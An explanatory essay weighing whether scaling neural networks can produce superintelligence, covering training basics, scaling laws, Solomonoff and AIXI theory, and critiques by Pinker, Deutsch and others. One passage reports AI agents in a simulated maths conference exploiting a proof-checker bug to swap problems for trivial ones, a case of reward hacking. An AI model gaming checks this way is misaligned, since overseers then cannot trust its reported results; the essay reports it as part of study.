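# Can Scaling Neural Networks Alone Produce Superintelligence? The Case For, and the Critique That They Lack Explanation and Understanding

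## What "scaling alone" and "superintelligence" mean

Scaling a neural network means increasing its size, the amount of data it trains on and the computing power used to train it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training sets those numbers, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, and they have become far more capable as their makers enlarged them. Some researchers expect the same process to end in superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of humans. Others think that bigger networks will only have better instincts, and that reasoning, explanation and understanding need something else.

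Both camps use the terms loosely. "Scaling" can mean building a larger version of last year's model or pursuing an open-ended research programme, and "superintelligence" sometimes means only "as good as a person".

### How a network learns

The basic unit is an artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function f. Boston University's course notes *Neural Networks I* give the formula:

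output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The most popular activation function f today, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, any stack of neurons would reduce to a single linear formula. Networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Learning means finding good values for the weights and biases.

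Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026), a 200-line program by a founding member of OpenAI, is a small example. It trains a network with 4,192 adjustable numbers on about 32,000 first names. The network reads a name one character at a time and predicts the next character. For "emma", the correct predictions are "e", then "m", and so on to a marker that ends the name. At each step, the network gives a probability to each of 27 possible outcomes, the 26 letters and the marker. The error at that step, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the character that came next. If that probability was 1, the loss is 0. A network that has learned nothing gives each outcome a probability of about 1/27, so its loss is about 3.3.

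For every weight, the program then works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Calculus yields the answer for all the weights in one backward pass through the network. Karpathy illustrates this with two numbers, a = 2 and b = 3, and a loss L = ab + a, which comes to 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004, so the slope for a is 4. The slope for b is 2. To bring L down, both numbers should shrink a little, a more than b. The general rule is

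new w = w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

where η is a small step size. (Karpathy's code uses a refinement that also averages recent slopes.)

After 1,000 of these steps, which take a laptop about a minute, the loss has fallen to around 2.37. The program now typically gives the right character a probability of about 1 in 11, up from 1 in 27. This modest gain is enough for it to produce plausible invented names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan". Nobody programmed in the rule that "q" and "u" go together or that names rarely have three consonants in a row. Karpathy comments that the network "doesn't learn explicit rules" but learns a probability distribution that happens to reflect them. He leaves readers to decide whether this amounts to understanding.

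### How developers make a current model

According to Karpathy, a commercial model uses the same core algorithm as this toy, but nearly everything around it changes. The training data is trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code instead of names. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole common word, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. The network has hundreds of billions of weights, and training it requires thousands of chips running for months. The usual design is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It alternates between attention, in which the computation at one token draws on the tokens before it, and ordinary layers of neurons that process each token separately. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues documents, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

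To turn the model into an assistant, developers keep training it in the same way on curated conversations. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model produces answers, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores them. Training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Automatic checks have become especially important. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes practice environments full of programming tasks and proofs with clear right answers, and credits them with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

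*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that over the past year these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use. According to Transformer, pretraining on human text still supplies most of what a model knows, and reinforcement learning refines how the model reasons with that knowledge.

Developers freeze the weights once training ends, but more computing power can still improve the model's answers. Researchers call the computing power used at this stage test-time compute. The model can use it to write out intermediate steps before answering (its chain of thought), or to make many attempts, from which a selection procedure picks one. Tools also help, since a model can call a search engine, look up documents, or write and run a short program. A frozen model can also learn within a conversation,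 because its next prediction depends on all the earlier text. But its weights don't change, so the next conversation starts without what it learned unless an outside memory has stored it.

### Superintelligence, human-level AI and single skills

The classic definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can. Bostrom denies that they are intellects, and points out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

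Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people can do more with better tools, so the standard would otherwise keep changing. In the extreme case, humans could match any machine by first building it.

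The two definitions differ widely. A system that surpassed the best living mathematician, novelist, negotiator and so on in practically every field would satisfy Bostrom, yet it might still fall short of what an entire research field could do in a decade. The definitions may also treat copies differently. Genewein and colleagues allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Bostrom's wording permits an ensemble of networked computers but requires an intellect, and it is unclear whether a million cooperating copies of a human-level model would be one. This matters because the number of copies is about the easiest thing to scale.

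Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a lower bar than superintelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can reason with general knowledge. Genewein and colleagues mean a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several rival definitions. One, common in surveys of experts, is a system that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. Another scores systems by percentage, with OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57, and lists long-term memory among the serious deficits. Both models are now old, but their uneven abilities are a reason to doubt that any system will reach human level at everything at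 once. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, as current models already are.

Genewein and colleagues don't count superhuman skill in one domain as superintelligence. They exclude DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and its AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because neither can do anything outside its domain.

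### Three readings of "scaling alone"

| Reading | What grows | An example inside it | An example outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The same pretraining recipe | A network with a hundred times the weights, trained on more text | Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems |
| Middle | Pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute, with ordinary engineering | Many more practice tasks and longer chains of thought | A new kind of network that predicts abstract states of the world instead of words |
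| Wide | Neural networks, plus whatever new algorithms people or AI find along the way | That same new kind of network | A hybrid that hands part of the thinking to a separate system of symbols and rules |

The narrow reading fits the period when OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-3, using much the same recipe but increasing the number of weights from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. Researchers also found that loss falls along regular curves, known as scaling laws, as networks grow. Few people now defend scaling in this narrow sense as a route to superintelligence, and the leading developers have all moved beyond it.

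Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, holds something close to the middle reading. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he described a hypothesis from 2017 called the "Big Blob of Compute". According to this hypothesis, clever new methods matter little and about seven things matter a lot: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the numbers stable. Predicting text and reaching a goal for a reward are both such objectives, so the hypothesis included reinforcement learning from the start. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning now shows the same kind of steady gains that pretraining showed before.

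What counts as "ordinary engineering" is a matter of judgement. Small improvements in efficiency surely do. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains from better algorithms to many incremental changes, and only a few to breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, is harder to classify. It fits the middle reading if developers achieve it by adding a memory and more training, but only the wide reading if it requires a new learning algorithm.

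Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this vagueness. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is probably the best-known sceptic. Transformer quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He proposes instead a network that compresses sights, sounds and words into abstract states and predicts those states. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, has left to build systems that learn purely from their own experience, with no human data to imitate. Both are betting against the middle reading but still rely on large neural networks, so on the wide reading they are optimists. Transformer notes the irony that models of LeCun's general type will need much more data before they can make the kind of jump that GPT-3 made.

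Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that the age of scaling has given way to an age of research, "just with big computers". His view is incompatible with the narrow reading but fits the wide one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation" and gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, which puts him on the border between the middle and wide readings. The view of Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, fits none of the three readings. He compares a language model to a net that still has holes however densely it is woven, and wants to combine the model with a symbolic procedure that manipulates explicit concepts.

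Both sides can cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods with plenty of computing power beat methods built on human knowledge, and Amodei told Patel that the Big Blob hypothesis is basically the same idea. Patel answered that Sutton is doubtful about language models. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton's objection is that a system with the true core of human learning would not need specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel. Someone can believe in scaling general methods and still think that the companies are scaling the wrong method.

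Both sides can quote *From AGI to ASI*. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods, including reinforcement learning and test-time compute, will not reach human-level AGI. They also write that theory gives some reason to think the current paradigm could reach superintelligence, though they call the arguments incomplete. The two statements are consistent because they count continual learning and better memory as "evolutions" of the paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as completely new architectures.

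In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling existing AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The news site The Decoder blurred this finding with the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey question covered existing AI approaches in general, and it didn't address what neural networks might do with new algorithms.

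The middle reading is most worth debating. Developers have already abandoned the narrow one in practice, and the wide one is very hard to refute because almost any success with neural networks would confirm it. A case that is harder to classify is one where a scaled-up model itself discovers the missing algorithm. Transformer mentions people who suspect that a paradigm shift is necessary but that humans need not be the ones to make it. If they are right, the middle reading is technically false, though its defenders will still feel vindicated.

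### The critique as three charges

Critics such as the physicist David Deutsch and the linguist Noam Chomsky have a deeper objection than that a component is missing. People often summarize it as "it only predicts the next word", but it combines separate criticisms, and one might be true of a network while another is false. For example, a chess master can understand a position but be unable to explain it, and a student can recite an explanation without understanding it.

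- Networks do no explicit reasoning. Their answers are fast learned responses, which critics call instinct, with no intermediate steps that anyone could state, check and revise.
- Networks have no explanations. They predict what usually happens without an account of why it happens, and such an account is what would cover cases that nobody has observed.
- Networks do not understand. They fail to grasp how the parts of a subject depend on one another well enough to use it in new situations, and some critics would add that understanding requires more than that.

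## The argument that scale is enough

No single text sets out the whole case for scaling. Its defenders have assembled it over several years from roughly four premises:

1. General methods that can use more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge.
2. A network that predicts text well enough must model whatever produced the text.
3. Ideal prediction, joined to planning, amounts to general intelligence.
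4. Nothing makes progress stop at the human level.

If all four are true, developers who keep enlarging a general predictor and train it to act on its predictions should eventually get a superintelligence, provided they have enough money, chips, energy and data.

### General methods and computing power

The claim about general methods comes from Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observes that researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But according to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which compounds to nearly 60-fold in ten years. As computing power grows, methods that can't use the increase fall behind those that can.

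In chess, the classic case, Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions on special hardware, after other researchers had spent decades trying to program in the insights of grandmasters. In Go, AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero surpassed it by learning only from games against itself. Speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024) that the basic algorithms of deep learning existed in the 1980s but became effective in the 2010s, when large datasets and graphics processors arrived.

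The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. His objection, as Bailey (2019) puts it in *The Wrong Classroom*, is that search and learning succeed only because people design them ingeniously, so none of Sutton's examples relies on search and learning alone. For example, the networks that replaced hand-made edge detectors in computer vision rely on an assumption, built in by people, that a cat looks much the same anywhere in a picture. Genewein and colleagues similarly point out that exhaustive search fails even in chess, where the big gains came from heuristics and learned estimates that guide the search.

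Sutton's defenders can answer that the bitter lesson is comparative. A transformer is a human design too, but it contains nothing specific to chess, grammar or chemistry, so it can make use of more data and computing power in all of them. That seems right, but it is a weaker premise than the claim that scale is enough. Any assumption built into a method narrows what it can learn. Genewein and colleagues warn that an assumption that helps when computing power is scarce can later limit progress, and that getting past the limit takes a new idea. The bitter lesson is good advice about which kind of method to pursue, but it doesn't show whether today's method is general enough, and Sutton himself doubts that language models are.

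### Why predicting text might require a model of the world

Ilya Sutskever's best-known example is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that the murderer is... To predict the next word, a reader must have followed the clues, because knowing the author's style isn't enough. Sutskever drew the general conclusion in a 2023 interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality."

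The essayist Gwern Branwen developed the idea in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after GPT-3 appeared. A network can lower its loss at first by learning which letters are common, then by learning words, then grammar. After these easy gains, removing the remaining errors takes knowledge or reasoning, such as keeping track of who knows what in a story. On this view, a network gains most of its intelligence while making the last small reductions in loss. Dario Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis relies on a similar idea.

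Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this argument the compression hypothesis and criticise it. A model that predicts text it has never seen can't have memorised that text, so it must have found regularities. Learning theory offers guarantees about models that are in some sense the simplest ones that fit the data. Advocates of scaling infer that the simplest model must simulate the process behind the data. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt this inference, because simplicity has a technical meaning in learning theory. The usual measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that a family of models can sort into two groups in every possible way. It has little to do with simulation, or even with size. The family sin(ωx) has one adjustable number, ω, but its dimension is infinite, because any number of points can be placed so that every possible sorting has a value of ω that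 produces it.

Another difficulty is that a network could have an excellent average loss and never solve a crime, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a novel is 100,000 tokens long and a model's loss averages 3 bits per token, or 300,000 bits in all. If there are ten equally likely suspects, solving the murder reduces that total by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is roughly one part in 90,000. One reply, based on Branwen's reasoning, is that the same skill of following clues also helps with contracts, proofs, bug reports and arguments, so the small reductions add up over trillions of tokens, and training has little else left to improve once the easy gains are gone. Still, the objective does not reward a real model of events more than a large set of tricks that achieves the same loss.

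The psychologist Steven Pinker thought GPT-3 was better described as a set of tricks. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), a debate published by Aaronson, he pointed out that GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. He suspected that such huge training sets at best made up for the lack of a world model. The comparison shows that the network learns very differently from a child, but a learner that needs far more data may still arrive at a correct model. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether they have done so.

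### Prediction, compression and the ideal learner

The third premise has a mathematical theory behind it, which starts from the fact that prediction and compression are the same problem. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a predictor. The sender can then encode each symbol in about

−log₂ p bits

where p is the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. Expected symbols get short codes and surprising ones get long codes. This formula is the training loss in different units, so a network with a lower loss is also a better compressor. Karpathy's little name generator shows the effect. Before training, a six-letter name plus the end marker costs about 33 bits. After training, a typical name of that length costs about 24.

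In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a design for the best possible predictor. It starts with every computer program that outputs a string of symbols and gives each a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It discards each program as soon as the program's output conflicts with the data, then predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote of the programs that remain.

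Suppose the data so far is 0101010101 and only two programs fit it. One is "repeat 01 forever", which is 12 bits long. The other is "write 01 five times, then 1 forever", which is 17 bits long. (The lengths are invented, and the real method considers infinitely many programs.) The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the method predicts that the next digit is 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97 percent. If the next digit is 1 instead, that rules out the shorter program, and the method then predicts from the longer one alone.

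The method learns quickly. If the 12-bit program is the source, the method gives the whole sequence, however long, a probability of at least 2⁻¹², so its total loss can't exceed 12 bits, even over a million symbols. Genewein and colleagues explain that, given this weighting, no predictor makes less error on average across all computable sources.

Prediction alone doesn't choose actions. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI adds that part. It keeps the same kind of weighted vote over all computable environments, including how each environment hands out rewards, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Shane Legg and Hutter then turned this into a measure of intelligence:

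intelligence of an agent = sum over all computable environments of 2⁻ᴷ × V

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V is the reward the agent can expect there. AIXI has the highest possible score. (Legg and Hutter are both co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, which goes some way to explaining its interest in this theory.)

Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining roughly approximates Solomonoff's method within limited resources, because it minimises prediction loss on a vast and varied body of text. In principle, the predictor can handle most of what is difficult in AIXI, with planning added on top. Reinforcement learning and test-time search might supply the planning, but Genewein and colleagues say that how well they do so is an open question.

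But nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because some programs run forever without producing their next symbol, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Some approximations improve with more computing power, but the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. A real network has a fixed number of weights and does a limited amount of computation for each token. Training adjusts those weights in small steps to reduce prediction error, and it may never find the best setting, even if a very good one exists. The theoretical argument has to assume that the network is expressive enough and the training procedure powerful enough, which are more or less the points in dispute. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't translate directly into a design for a modern engine.

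The theory does answer the popular objection that a system can't be intelligent if it only predicts, because a good enough predictor, with some planning, would be as intelligent as anything could be. How close a particular network comes to that ideal is an empirical question.

### A ceiling at human level?

Training on human text appears to limit how far a network can progress. If it learns to write what people would write, then perfect success seems to mean writing like a person, mistakes included, and more ability would only make it a better imitator.

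A deeper version of this worry is that models may depend on people for new concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis due to one of them, Alexander Lerchner. Suppose a modern model were trained on as many tokens as today, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, since it would have no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Today's models get such concepts ready-made from people. If the hypothesis is right, these models may be superhuman only in speed and memory, and their rapid progress on tests may reflect mastery of what humans already know.

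The thought experiment is suggestive, but its standard is oddly high, because no individual from before Newton got to general relativity either. A whole society needed centuries of experiments and arguments to get there. A fairer comparison would be with a model that could run experiments, keep its results and go on learning, which pretraining on old books would not produce.

Defenders of scaling also reply that reinforcement learning doesn't imitate. When answers are checked automatically, a method that no human has used can score full marks. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go this way, shows how the process can build on its own results. The network predicts good moves, a search improves on those predictions, and further training teaches the network to predict what the search found. Language models have since produced new proofs, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid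 flow, so human text was evidently not a hard limit there.

This reply works only where a reliable check exists. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap the problem for a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents. Under strong training pressure, models learn to exploit flaws in a check as readily as they learn to produce good answers. For a business strategy or a theory of history, there may be no automatic check.

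The training text has millions of authors. To predict all of them, a model has to draw on medicine, Portuguese law and organic chemistry, and nobody knows all three to a professional standard. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued. A chemist copies a measured boiling point from an instrument, but a model that predicts the number in advance must know or calculate it. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of any one person, but it doesn't follow that training gets a model anywhere near the performance the objective would reward.

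Speed is another possible route past the human level. In the 2022 debate, Aaronson, a computer scientist, imagined an AI that thinks whatever Einstein would have thought, only a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker objected that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speed-up would make almost no difference. If each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can only reach theories about ten bits longer. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein wouldn't search blindly, because by assumption it has the real Einstein's gift for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed.

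Aaronson is right on that point, but Pinker's second objection still holds. Telescopes, accelerators and clinical trials take time to produce data, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold wouldn't speed up science a thousandfold. This matters a great deal in medicine and hardly at all in pure mathematics.

Lastly, developers can run many copies of a system. Genewein and colleagues consider a case in which individual systems get stuck at human level while computing power keeps growing, so that millions or billions of copies could run at once, each far faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this would not already be superintelligence, and suggest that the central question may be whether scaling can continue for long enough. They cite an estimate that the population of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn a thousand copies into more than fifteen million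 in three years. Copies can also share what they learn much faster than people can.

Running many copies of a human-level system might not be enough to produce superintelligence. Human organisations benefit from the variety of people in them as well as from parallel work, and it is unclear how far identical copies, which share the same blind spots, can substitute for that variety. The bigger limitation is that the argument applies only if a human-level system already exists. It supports the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, but it is not evidence that scaling will reach human level.

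### Is intelligence one quantity?

All of this assumes that "above human level" means something, and Pinker has long denied that it means much. *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book published in Popular Science, calls it a fallacy to treat intelligence as a "miraculous elixir" that animals, people and machines have in different amounts. It describes intelligence as a "contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue some goal in some domain. Such knowledge comes from forming explanations and testing them against reality, and running an algorithm faster doesn't provide it.

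In Aaronson's debate, Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He concluded that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". For example, a basketball tactic that is clever if you want to win is stupid if you want to lose. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor g. Pinker accepts this but compares g to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves.

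The argument resumed in autumn 2026. Pinker repeated his objection in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), a reply to the psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a debate about AI risk. Alexander responded in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass humans. He also reviewed Pinker's earlier statements about the limits of AI. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making the blunders of smaller ones, such as failing to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he noted that the AIs of the day couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. Later models overcame such problems.

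To support the idea that intelligence is one thing, Alexander cites studies that found something like g in rats and primates, and work that compares different species. He says AI systems show a similar pattern, because the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

Pinker's forecasts have clearly held up poorly. But Alexander's simple argument has a gap, since a series can rise forever without passing a given point (0.9, 0.99, 0.999... never reaches 1). He concedes that progress will level off eventually, and says only that nobody has a good reason to expect that to happen just below the human level. This is a reasonable reply to someone who claims to know there is a ceiling at that level, but it isn't evidence against one.

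The pattern across AI systems is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each generation had more computing power, more data and more training on nearly everything, so all its scores would tend to rise even if the abilities were unrelated, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin dispute that IQ tests measure g in language models, because the models' results lack the correlations that give the tests their meaning in people. However, the case for scaling probably doesn't need g, only the claim that scaling improves a wide range of abilities together, whatever the mechanism.

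Superintelligence doesn't have to be a single quantity. A system could meet Bostrom's definition even if each of its abilities relied on a separate mechanism. Legg and Hutter published a normative model of general intelligence in 2007, although Pinker wrote in 2022 that no logician had ever outlined one. Their score is a weighted average of performance across endlessly many goals and environments. Pinker could fairly respond that an average over all computable worlds is a poor measure of competence in ours, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that criticism.

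Pinker published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), in November. Brock has since argued, in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He notes that Legg and Hutter themselves collected about 70 definitions of intelligence.

### Could any evidence refute the scaling hypothesis?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak and a strong scaling hypothesis. The weak one is that loss on unseen data falls as a power of the computing power used in training:

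loss = a × (computing power)⁻ᵏ

They report values of k between 0.07 and 0.35 across tasks. With those values, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by between 15 and 55 percent. If the curve went flat, the weak hypothesis would be false. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the hypothesis testable but not very interesting, because people care about what models can do, not about loss for its own sake.

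The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that no result could refute it, since it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. They add that the suddenness may be an illusion. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, so that it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers goes from 3 percent to 33 to 77. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers therefore makes steady progress look like a sudden jump. They cite work from 2023 that found this with GPT models on arithmetic, where the jump disappeared under a score that counted partial success.

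Their conclusion depends largely on their definition, which makes unpredictability part of the hypothesis and so rules out predictions. Defenders of scaling can drop that part, and some have. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a list of simple problems that GPT-3 failed, and Alexander predicted that larger successors would solve them. His prediction concerned particular tasks and systems, and it could have turned out wrong. Genewein and colleagues also describe statistical methods that combine many benchmarks into one scale and extrapolate it to future models. Such predictions are close to what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for when they recommend that researchers register their hypotheses in advance.

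The claim that scaling will eventually produce superintelligence can't be refuted if it specifies no size or date, because a defender can respond to any failure by asking for a bigger model. That doesn't make the claim false, since "There is a cure for this disease" can't be refuted by failed attempts either, and people sensibly look for cures. But because failures can't test the scaling claim, its support comes from the arguments for it and from the narrower predictions that have come true.

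Critics can be just as hard to refute. In Aaronson's debate, Pinker wrote that even if each new GPT avoided the blunders of the last, this wouldn't show that the series was approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is". If a critic says that networks lack understanding but names no performance that would count as understanding, no future model could disprove the claim.

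## The argument that prediction is not explanation or understanding

A critic can accept that scaling improves networks' predictions and still deny that it leads to superintelligence, because better prediction may never produce reasoning, explanation or understanding.

### Instinct without reasoning

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Most adults know 2 + 2 without trying but have to work out 17 × 24. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The quick System 1 answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then 2x + 1 = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. Kahneman stressed that the two systems are useful fictions and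 not parts of the brain.

Applied to neural networks, the distinction gives this argument:

1. To produce a token, a network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard.
2. Such a pass is a fast learned response, like System 1, with no steps that anyone could state, check and revise.
3. Explicit reasoning consists of steps like that.
4. So networks do not reason explicitly, and bigger ones only have better instincts.

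Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, used Kahneman's terms in a 2019 lecture. He said deep learning had done well at System 1 tasks, such as recognising images and speech, and that System 2 should come next. He hoped to achieve this with new kinds of neural network, so he was criticising the methods of the time, not neural networks in general.

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that a neural network fits smooth curves through its examples, which suits recognising a face but not applying an exact rule. He gives the example of sorting a list. A few lines of code can sort a list of any length perfectly, but training a network to do this from examples is very hard. Chollet expects an intelligent machine to search for programs, guided by learned intuition.

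Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, divide the work in a similar way. Their puzzle solver contains no neural network. It searches for short programs that fit the examples, and people can read all of its reasoning. Almost anyone would call this explicit reasoning, but the solver still needs pattern-matchers to guide its search. They don't want the field to return to purely symbolic programs, and they got better results by combining theirs with a network. Something like instinct therefore seems to be part of reasoning, as well as an alternative to it.

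The weakest premise is the one about the single pass. A model that writes out a chain of thought makes thousands of passes, each drawing on what the earlier ones wrote, so it can do more computation on a harder question. Critics can answer that every pass is still an instinct and that the chain is just a string of them, but this is also true of people. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper remembers that 7 × 4 is 28. The calculation counts as reasoning because the person arranges remembered facts into steps, keeps the intermediate results and can correct them.

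The written steps also have to produce the answer. The network could have computed the answer already, then written steps that played no part in producing it. People can do this too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, then said they had chosen it for its quality.

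An experimenter can test whether a model relies on its written steps by changing one of them. Suppose a model calculating 17 × 24 has written that 10 × 24 = 240 and 7 × 24 = 168, and the experimenter changes 168 to 178. If the model relies on these steps, it should now answer 418 or correct the error. Correcting the error is an even better sign. If it answers 408 without mentioning the error, it probably didn't use the written steps to get its answer.

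For Deutsch, passing such tests would still not show that a machine can create new ideas. In a podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he calls adding 357 to 753 in one's head "mindless" because the goal is well defined. He contrasts it with gardening, where the gardener has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and keeps guessing at it while working. System 2 covers both activities, so a machine could reason explicitly without ever having a new idea.

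### Theories as guesses

Deutsch's view comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that nobody can derive a theory from observations. Seeing many white swans doesn't prove that all swans are white, and one black swan refutes the claim. Observations don't supply the theory either, because people need some idea of what to look for before they can observe anything useful. Theories start as guesses, which can come from anywhere, and people then criticise and test them.

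Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy*, turn this into a case against current AI. They compare a trained network to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which the farmer feeds every day. The chicken concludes that the farmer's arrival means food, until the day he comes to kill it. More days of feeding would only have made the chicken more confident. Combined with Deutsch's writings, their argument runs roughly as follows:

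1. People create explanations by guessing and criticising, and cannot extract them from data.
2. Training a network only extracts regularities from data.
3. So training does not create explanations, although a network can repeat the ones that people have written down.
4. Nobody knows how people create explanations, and until somebody finds out, nobody will build a machine that can.

Deutsch also argues that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. His example in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) is the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone and releases her on condition that she returns every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, grieves and makes the world cold. The myth correctly predicts a winter every year, but almost any detail could be changed without affecting that prediction,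 including which god is responsible and why. If the ancient Greeks had learned that Australia is warm when Greece is cold, they could have kept the myth by saying that Demeter chills only her own surroundings.

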